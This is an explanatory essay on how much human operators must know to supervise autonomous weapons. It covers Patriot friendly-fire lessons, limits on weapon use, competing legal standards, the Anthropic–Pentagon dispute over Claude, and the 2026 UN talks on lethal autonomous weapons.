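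Hawley argues that the routine drills the Army relied on before 2003 leave people, like software, poorly prepared for unfamiliar situations. He wants crews to build expertise by working through hard cases, such as a track that looks like a missile but follows a route that friendly aircraft use, so that they learn from experience when to trust the system and when to check it. He thinks that without this expertise, the weapon is fully automated in practice, even with someone at the console.

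After the 2003 accidents, the Army added similar situations to its training, and instructors began teaching crews to question the system's classifications. But Hawley reported in 2017 that courses had not become much longer and that the Army still moved people to other jobs before they became truly proficient. Mistakes like those of 2003 still happened in tests of new software, especially when events departed from the script.

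The Pentagon's own testers reached a similar conclusion in their 2013 report, which said that Patriot training "remains inadequate to prepare operators for complex Patriot engagements", as it had been in tests of the two previous software versions. The Army had moved many experienced operators to units about to deploy, so the latest test may have made its crews look worse than usual. But that would not explain the same finding in the two earlier tests, and any army that moves people this way will sometimes go to war with inexperienced crews. The 2015 report repeated the finding without a new test, and the recommendation to improve training was still open.

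Simulators can help because they can show a crew more misclassified aircraft in one afternoon than it might meet in a career. Hawley doubts that they are enough, since extreme situations are the hardest to train for and the ones in which a skilled person matters most. A simulator can reproduce only the failures its programmers thought of. If it produces an error every few minutes, it also doesn't prepare a crew for an error that comes without warning after a quiet month. Some exercises should therefore last for hours and contain no errors.

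Public sources do not show whether Patriot training is now good enough. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Army's Patriot Air and Missile Defense System* (2026) reports that the system still has an automatic mode but that the Army stopped using it because of past friendly-fire incidents. This appears to conflict with the Army manual quoted by Brookings, which describes automatic fire as the usual method against ballistic missiles. The practice may have changed since the manual was written, or "automatic" may have a different meaning in each source.

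If crews now approve every shot, they will get less practice at supervising the automatic mode, which a heavy missile attack could force them to switch on.

The Army is also introducing a new command system, IBCS, that links Patriot batteries with other radars and launchers. DOT&E assessed how well soldiers could operate it and whether their training was adequate, but put the findings in a classified report.

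The other evidence is indirect. In The War Zone's *Overworked U.S. Army Patriot Air Defense Force To Grow By A Quarter*, a senior officer calls the Patriot the Army's "most stressed force element" and says one battalion had been in the Middle East for nearly 500 days. Long deployments give crews experience but leave less time for hard exercises. The Army also plans to add three battalions between 2029 and 2031, which will need more trained operators.

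### Limiting what the weapon can do

Commanders can also reduce how much the supervisor needs to know. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a joint report by the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI and the Red Cross (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), describes three types of control.

Controls on the weapon restrict its targets, where and how long it operates, and the size of its effects, and can make it shut down if it exceeds those limits. Controls on the environment keep away people and objects that should not be attacked, for example by closing a stretch of sea to civilian ships. Controls on human-machine interaction let a person watch the weapon and step in, and include training that person to do so.

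A hypothetical drone illustrates how limits on a weapon's use work. The drone searches farmland for enemy vehicles and sees one harmless vehicle an hour for every 10 square kilometres it covers. It mistakes 2% of these harmless vehicles for military ones. If its crew restricts it to attacking tanks, which look less like ordinary traffic, it mistakes only 0.2% of them for targets.

| Targets, area and duration | Harmless vehicles seen | Wrong attacks expected per flight |
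|---|---|---|
| Any military vehicle, 100 km², 5 hours | 50 | 1 |
| Any military vehicle, 10 km², 5 hours | 5 | 0.1 |
| Any military vehicle, 10 km², 30 minutes | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| Tanks only, 10 km², 30 minutes | 0.5 | 0.001 |

With the widest settings, a supervisor would have to know what traffic to expect across 100 square kilometres over five hours, and how the drone's software handles buses, ambulances and tractors. With the tightest, they would mainly need to know whether a bulldozer, a friendly tank or anything else that looks like a tank could enter a small area in the next half hour. A crew could check much of that with a reconnaissance drone before launch.

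A smaller area and a shorter flight also mean that the drone finds fewer enemy vehicles. If those vehicles were spread evenly over the farmland, the drone would make a hundredth as many attacks, both right and wrong, and the share that were wrong would stay the same. The main benefit comes from choosing the area well. If the crew has just seen tanks in one field and no civilians nearby, the limits can keep the drone over that field and end its flight before the crew's information is out of date.

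### Limits or live supervision?

On these figures, limits reduce wrong attacks far more than a supervisor does. On the widest settings, a supervisor who caught 80% of the mistakes would cut wrong attacks from 1 to 0.2 per flight, while the tightest settings would cut them to 0.001 without a supervisor. Limits also don't depend on anyone staying alert, and an enemy cannot jam a timer inside the drone. An area limit is less secure because it depends on navigation, and an enemy may be able to fake satellite signals.

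Those figures hold only if the traffic stays as the crew expected. Suppose 100 vehicles carrying refugees, many of them tractors, turn onto a road through the area ten minutes after launch. Even at an error rate of 0.2%, the expected number of wrong attacks rises to 0.2, which is 200 times what the crew planned for. A supervisor with live video could see the convoy and call off the attack. Although limits prevent more mistakes than supervision does on an ordinary flight, a supervisor can respond to unexpected changes.

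Landmines are an extreme example of relying on limits without a supervisor. Armies fenced off minefields and put up warning signs, but Boulanin and colleagues judge that these measures failed to protect civilians. A 1997 treaty banned anti-personnel mines. But mines stay active for years, so they are weaker evidence about limits on a drone that shuts down after half an hour.

Boulanin and colleagues conclude that most situations call for all three types of control, and that decisions made earlier cannot replace control at the time of use. If one type is weak, the others have to be stricter. For example, a crew that expects jamming should limit the weapon to a smaller area and a shorter flight, because the crew may not be able to intervene later.

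Supervision itself may also need more people than armed forces would like. Boulanin and colleagues cite a formula from the robotics researchers Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke:

people needed = vehicles + payloads + 1

One drone with one payload (the equipment it carries, such as a camera or a weapon) would need three people, with one for the drone, one for the payload and one as a safety officer. This conflicts with the aim of having one person supervise many drones. An army that cannot spare the people has another reason to set tight limits on use.

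The type of target matters most. A tank will still be a tank after a weapon's half-hour flight, but a soldier can surrender or be wounded seconds before an attack, and no limit on area or duration accounts for that. Boulanin and colleagues therefore think that weapons aimed at people are likely to need a human controller or supervisor in all circumstances, while weapons aimed only at objects might not need one in a few narrow cases.

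## What laws and policies require of the supervisor

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, and American policy does not require anyone to watch one while it is in use. The four main competing standards for the human role differ in who must supervise the weapon, what people must know, and who checks compliance.

| Standard | Must a person supervise during use? | What must people know? | Who checks? |
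|---|---|---|---|
| "Appropriate levels of human judgment" (US policy) | No | What the weapon's autonomy can and cannot do in realistic conditions | Testers and, for some weapons, senior officials |
| "Meaningful human control" (campaigners and many states) | Usually, but definitions vary | The weapon, the target area and the likely effects | Nobody yet, because no treaty has adopted it |
| The Red Cross position | Yes, with the means to intervene | Enough to predict and explain the effects | States, under binding rules that do not yet exist |
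| "Meaningful human command" (some military researchers) | Not necessarily | The purpose of the mission, its limits and its risks | The chain of command |

Two hypothetical cases illustrate the consequences of these standards. In the first, an officer approves all 200 strikes that a computer recommends during a shift, without knowing the evidence for any of them. In the second, a commander has just seen three enemy tanks in an empty field and sends a drone to attack them, knowing exactly what its software can recognise. The drone has no radio link, so nobody can call it back during its half-hour flight.

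### Appropriate levels of human judgment

Under Directive 3000.09, designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate". According to the Congressional Research Service, this judgement covers decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and does not require manual control of it. A weapon can therefore comply even if nobody watches it.

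The directive's more specific provisions require testers to show that a weapon works as expected in realistic conditions against an adaptive enemy, and that it stays within the time and area its operators intend. The interface must be easy for trained operators to understand, show the system's status and provide clear procedures for switching its functions on and off. Operators' training must cover what the weapon's autonomy can and cannot do.

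*A Human-Centric Framework* (Deveraux, 2026), a US Army War College monograph, highlights a further requirement that systems be "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel". Deveraux takes this to mean that operators must be able to explain why the machine acted, both at the time and afterwards. That would be hard with a neural network, because even its developers may not know which features it relies on. But "relevant personnel" could also mean engineers, in which case the supervisor might never get an explanation.

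Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the armed forces field them. The vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the under secretary for policy take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition joins them for the second. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the reviews in cases of urgent military need.

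An officer who approves every proposed attack is using a semi-autonomous weapon, which is exempt from this review. The rules on training and interfaces still apply, and the United States considers that reflexive approval involves little if any judgement. But the directive's main checks take place before the weapon reaches its crew, so they can establish that the design allows judgement but not that an officer used it in a particular attack.

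The commander with the drone complies, provided that the officials approved the drone and it keeps to its limits.

### Meaningful human control

The British campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013 to describe what a treaty should require. Article 36 says that someone who presses a fire button whenever a computer prompts them, without understanding the situation, does not have such control. It says users need predictable technology, accurate information about the weapon and the target area, and time to judge and act. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026), delivered by the campaign coalition at the UN talks in March, also treats users' "functional understanding" of a weapon as a key part of meaningful control.

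The officer therefore fails, but campaigners are less united about the commander, because they disagree about whether decisions made before launch can amount to control. In 2025, the chair of the UN talks asked states whether people could exercise control indirectly in some situations, before the weapon selects its target, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* describes a few participants who took the opposite view and wanted it made explicit that people must always keep judgement and control over a weapon's critical functions, which include selecting and attacking targets.

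The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven (2018) give a more exact definition, with two conditions, in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. The "tracking" condition requires the system to respond to the relevant facts around it and to the reasons that matter to the people who design and use it. The "tracing" condition requires at least one person involved in the system's design or use to understand what it can do and to recognise that others may rightly hold them responsible for the results.

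The commander meets the tracing condition. Whether the drone meets the tracking condition depends on what happens in the field. If a tank's crew climbs out and surrenders, the commander would want to call off the attack, but a drone that recognises only the shape of a tank will still attack.

A weapon might meet the tracing condition even with the ignorant officer at the console, because the person who understands the system can be an engineer or a headquarters planner. That may be enough to decide who is responsible, but not to ensure supervision, because an engineer away from the console cannot catch a wrong label in the next ten seconds.

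### The Red Cross position

The Red Cross starts from the fact that the user of an autonomous weapon "does not choose, or even know, the specific target(s)", as quoted in Article 36's *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024). In 2021 the Red Cross recommended banning autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and all those that target people. For other autonomous weapons, it proposed limits on targets, area, duration and scale, and on use where civilians are present. It also called for effective human supervision of these weapons, with the ability to intervene and deactivate them in time.

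The officer would fail for lack of understanding. The commander's drone meets nearly every limit, since it attacks military objects in one empty field for half an hour, but it fails because nobody can intervene.

This result can be criticised because the commander's attack is among the least dangerous uses of an autonomous weapon. If an army treated the required live link as the main safeguard, it might even choose to use a supervised drone in a crowded town rather than an unsupervised one in an empty field. The Red Cross proposal avoids that by requiring the limits as well as the link. A stronger defence of the proposal is that commanders can be wrong about what is in the field, and they are least likely to allow for this when they feel well informed. The joint report with SIPRI left open the possibility that, in a few narrow cases, a weapon aimed only at objects would not need a supervisor,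 and the commander's drone could be one of those cases.

### Command instead of control

Some military researchers think the word "control" focuses attention on the wrong moment. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) argues that meaningful human control assumes machines with little autonomy and people who micromanage them. It proposes an alternative based on mission command, a practice with roots in the Prussian army. A commander tells subordinates what to achieve and why, sets the limits and the acceptable risk, and lets them decide how to do it.

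Hepworth and colleagues list four functions of mission command: establishing intent, assigning roles, setting rules and constraints, and monitoring progress. The commander with the drone seems close to an ideal case of mission command, because all the important judgements come before launch, but the commander can no longer monitor progress once the drone has flown out of contact.

Mission command also depends on subordinates who understand the purpose of their orders. A lieutenant sent to destroy tanks will probably hold fire if the crews have surrendered. Hepworth and colleagues themselves answer "Yes and No" to whether machines can meet several of the principles. With today's weapons, the commander therefore has to put into the settings whatever a human subordinate would have understood without being told. Mission command offers no reason to keep the job of the officer who approves everything.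 It would move the effort to whoever writes the orders, which is an improvement only if that person understands the weapon better than the officer did.

Deveraux makes a similar argument about American policy. He contends that people are always in control of autonomous weapons, because they design them, give them missions and decide when and where to use them. In his view, the directive explains how to get a weapon approved but gives commanders too little guidance on employing it. He proposes rules in four areas:

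- **Certification:** one organisation, such as the Army's artillery or aviation centre, would train and certify the people who plan for and use these weapons.
- **Authority:** a lawful plan by certified staff would count as the "appropriate" judgement, and commanders would not have to seek permission from needlessly high levels.
- **Restrictions:** a checklist would make each unit set limits for the particular mission, alongside some general limits on targets and situations.
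- **Accountability:** units would have to report and investigate unintended engagements and pass on the lessons, possibly through a database like the one for aviation accidents.

If people are always in control by definition, saying that they are in control does not distinguish good practice from bad. By this definition, the Patriot crews of 2003 were in control, and so were the people who programmed the drone that exploded in Zaporizhzhia. But Deveraux's practical proposals do not depend on the definition, and some address known failures. For example, a body responsible for both training and accident reports could more easily have told the Patriot's instructors about the system's misclassifications.

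Deveraux's checklist would suit the commander, who already knows the field, the target and the drone. It would be of little use to a crew under missile attack, because they have no time to plan each engagement. He treats missile defence separately, as people and machines working as a team.

### The American rules in December 2026

The January 2023 text of the directive probably still applied in early December 2026. The presidential memorandum of 5 June gave the Pentagon until 3 September to update it, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version.

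Congress has considered writing parts of the directive into law. On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence bill, which included rules for autonomous weapons. According to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but makes it more specific. Weapons would have to allow human supervision, include a way to intervene or end an attack, and give the people in charge enough data to monitor them. The weapons would also have to record the data and logic behind each choice of target.

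These provisions would go further than the current directive, which requires a live supervisor only in its definition of supervised weapons. The commander's drone would probably fail because it has no link through which someone could supervise it, although the committee might accept a timer as a means of ending the attack. The officer's system could pass even if the person at the screen is not paying attention, because a rule that a weapon must allow supervision applies only to the equipment.

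The draft bill would also create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. If crews reported the bad engagements that supervisors prevented, the repository could provide the missing count of them. But the bill relies on the Pentagon's operational test office to check the weapons, and the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

Arms Control Today reports that the committee largely endorsed the Pentagon's enthusiasm for autonomous weapons and urged it to "maximize uses" of the technology. The provisions came mostly from a Democratic bill, and the Republican majority accepted them. As of the magazine's July/August issue, only the committee had approved them. They bind the Pentagon only if both houses of Congress keep them in the final bill and it becomes law.

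### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026 Anthropic, which supplies the AI model Claude to the Pentagon, also tried to set a condition on human oversight by seeking assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude in fully autonomous weapons.

Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted in a February statement that such weapons might prove critical to national defence. But he argued that the most advanced AI systems of the time were not reliable enough to run them, and that without proper oversight the weapons could not be trusted to show the judgement of trained troops. He offered to work with the Pentagon on reliability.

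The Pentagon insisted on the freedom to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it did not want to use AI to develop weapons that operate without human involvement. The Pentagon later designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the two sides went to court.

The two public positions on oversight are further apart than they sound, because neither "lawful" use nor "human involvement" requires a supervisor. American policy permits a weapon that nobody supervises once it has passed review, and a person who activates such a weapon is involved in some sense. The Pentagon's best argument is that officials who answer to an elected government already review such weapons and should be the ones to decide, whereas a contract with a supplier would give part of that decision to a private company. That argument doesn't address Amodei's claim about the reliability of early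 2026 models, which only tests of a particular weapon with a particular model could settle.

### What users must understand under the UN draft

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty whose 128 member states decide by consensus. Their Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS) worked from a draft that its chair revised repeatedly. The 18 December version, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", a phrase that had replaced "meaningful human control" in the talks.

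Under that draft, states should test weapons realistically and train operators and the chain of command to make sure that people understand what a weapon can and cannot do in its expected use, and what effects it will have in different circumstances. To reduce the risk of unintended engagements, states should provide understandable interfaces, instructions and training. They should also take measures against automation bias.

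These clauses describe the right knowledge, but most of them use "should", and the draft left states to check their own compliance. The draft also treated the two invented people very differently from how campaigners' versions of human control would treat them.

The draft does not cover the officer's case, because it applies to weapons that identify, select and engage targets "without intervention by a human operator", and the officer intervenes 200 times a shift. The 2024 draft had also covered weapons that need only "nominal human input" after activation, which the advocacy group Article 36 welcomed, but the December 2025 version removed that extension.

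The commander could comply without any link to the drone. The draft requires that people be able to deactivate a weapon in time "and/or" that the weapon be able to destroy or deactivate itself, so a drone that shuts down after half an hour would meet the requirement.

The group weakened the text further before adopting its final report on 4 September 2026. The fullest account is *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), an article in the South Korean news magazine 한겨레21. It follows a clause requiring a weapon's workings to be adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. That wording had already been dropped once when Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) asked in January for its return, and the chair's June draft included it.

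In September, Russia, India and Israel objected that terms such as "explainable" and "traceable" were unclear. A representative of the University of Nottingham replied that engineers in AI and robotics already use them, and offered definitions. Türkiye argued that absolute predictability is unrealistic for a system that learns. Pakistan answered that nobody was asking for absolute predictability, only for predictable weapons. Italy defended traceability and explainability as safeguards against unintended engagements. None of these terms appears in the final report.

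Pakistan had the stronger argument, because a supervisor needs to know when a weapon is likely to fail, not everything it will do. Removing "traceable" may matter even more in practice, because investigators need a record of what the weapon sensed and did to tell a crew's mistake from a fault in the weapon.

The group also dropped a ban on using weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as the law of war requires. Israel argued that the law requires only a reasonable effort to estimate harm from the information available before an attack. The United States considered the ban redundant because another clause already required lawful use. Austria replied that the ban had been in the text for a long time without objection and simply reflected existing law. The group also removed both the limits on how many engagements a weapon may carry out by itself and a rule against changing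 its targets or mission settings without a person's approval.

The order of the words "judgement" and "control" also caused a dispute. Pakistan had explained in 2025 that human judgement means deciding, for example, whether a target is lawful and whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive. It defined human control as being able to act on that judgement by starting, stopping or changing an attack. By these definitions, the officer has control without judgement. The commander has judgement, and also has control when choosing the settings but not after launch.

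The final version reverses the order to "control and human judgement". According to 한겨레21, Portugal and Pakistan feared that this would allow control without a human involved. On that reading, the drone's own software could supply the control, and the commander would still comply.

A requirement about understanding did remain in the report. The chair, Robert in den Bosch, told a meeting the following week that the report's measures for reducing risk rest on a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and its expected effects in different circumstances. His speech is in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript. This requirement is weaker than requiring the supervisor to actually understand the weapon.

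Austria complained at that meeting that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute. This is consistent with the document list kept by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, which shows a revised draft report circulating on 3 September, one day before the group adopted the final report. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) nevertheless describes the result as a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

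### The Geneva conference of November 2026

The CCW's members met in Geneva in November to decide what to do with the report. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had called for a binding treaty by the end of 2026, according to Arms Control Today's *Guterres Calls for Autonomous Weapons Controls*. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states that wanted to negotiate one. The campaign counted 98 states that supported or were open to binding rules, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

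Russia and the United States opposed such a mandate. Russia said that existing law already covers these weapons. In September it had called human control important but wanted each state to choose its own forms and methods. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Britain and China took less definite positions before the conference. Britain wanted a new mandate with broad support, and China wanted one acceptable to all.

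Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the proposal was weakened during the last night. A "protocol" became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning, the text still called on states to "negotiate" an instrument with prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to those words, and they were gone by half past three. Løvold favours a treaty, and some of the account relies on what delegates reportedly said behind closed doors.

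On 21 November the conference gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate" an instrument by consensus. States will decide whether it should be binding only after they have drafted it. The Swiss president of the conference, Julien Thöni, defended this as a significant step forward, given that the rules let any state block a treaty mandate. The Red Cross regretted the outcome and again called for binding rules that preserve "meaningful human control".

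Little will change for supervisors before 2029 unless states act elsewhere. The law of war still applies to anyone who uses an autonomous weapon, but each state will decide what its supervisors must know and will check its own compliance.

### Who takes the blame

A rule that puts a person in charge can make matters worse if it changes only who gets punished. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) argues that the human operator nearest to an automated system can absorb the blame for a failure, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. This protects the technology and its makers, although the operator had little control over what happened. Her examples include Three Mile Island and the 2009 Air France crash.

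In a later example, a self-driving car that Uber was testing killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 while its safety driver was looking at a phone. American accident investigators also faulted Uber for poor oversight of its drivers. The company had earlier cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, but the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

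The Patriot officer whom an Army board wanted to reprimand after the loss of the F/A-18 fits Elish's description well. The officer had not designed the automatic mode, written the training or decided how long crews stayed in their posts. The captain of the Gettysburg fits it less well. Investigators found that his decision was wrong given the information he had, so he had made a serious mistake even if he was also a convenient target for blame.

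A good reply to Elish's objection is that a named person who must answer for a weapon's mistakes has a reason to insist on working sensors, proper training and enough staff, and the organisation cannot pretend that nobody was in charge. Without such a person, there may be no blame and no pressure to improve. Conversely, Stop Killer Robots holds that people can be meaningfully responsible only if they have meaningful control.

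The reply works only if the named person has the power to change something. A sergeant who will face a court martial for a wrong shot has every reason to want a better display, but cannot order one. If the sergeant takes all the blame, the officials who could order it have less reason to. The directive's senior review is more useful because it names officials who can withhold approval until a weapon has passed its tests. But the review exempts most defensive supervised weapons, the class that includes the Patriot and Aegis and has the best-documented record of shooting down friendly aircraft.

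Responsibility could also fall on several people. The supervisor would answer for ignoring good evidence, the commander for choosing the mode and the limits, and the officials for fielding a weapon they knew was faulty. A supervisor would need a recognised right to refuse the job, for example when the IFF equipment is broken.

Investigators would need records of more than one incident to divide the blame this way. The near-miss repository in the Senate draft or Deveraux's proposed database could provide them. A single mistaken launch looks like an operator's error, but twenty similar near misses at different batteries would suggest a problem with the software, the display or the training.
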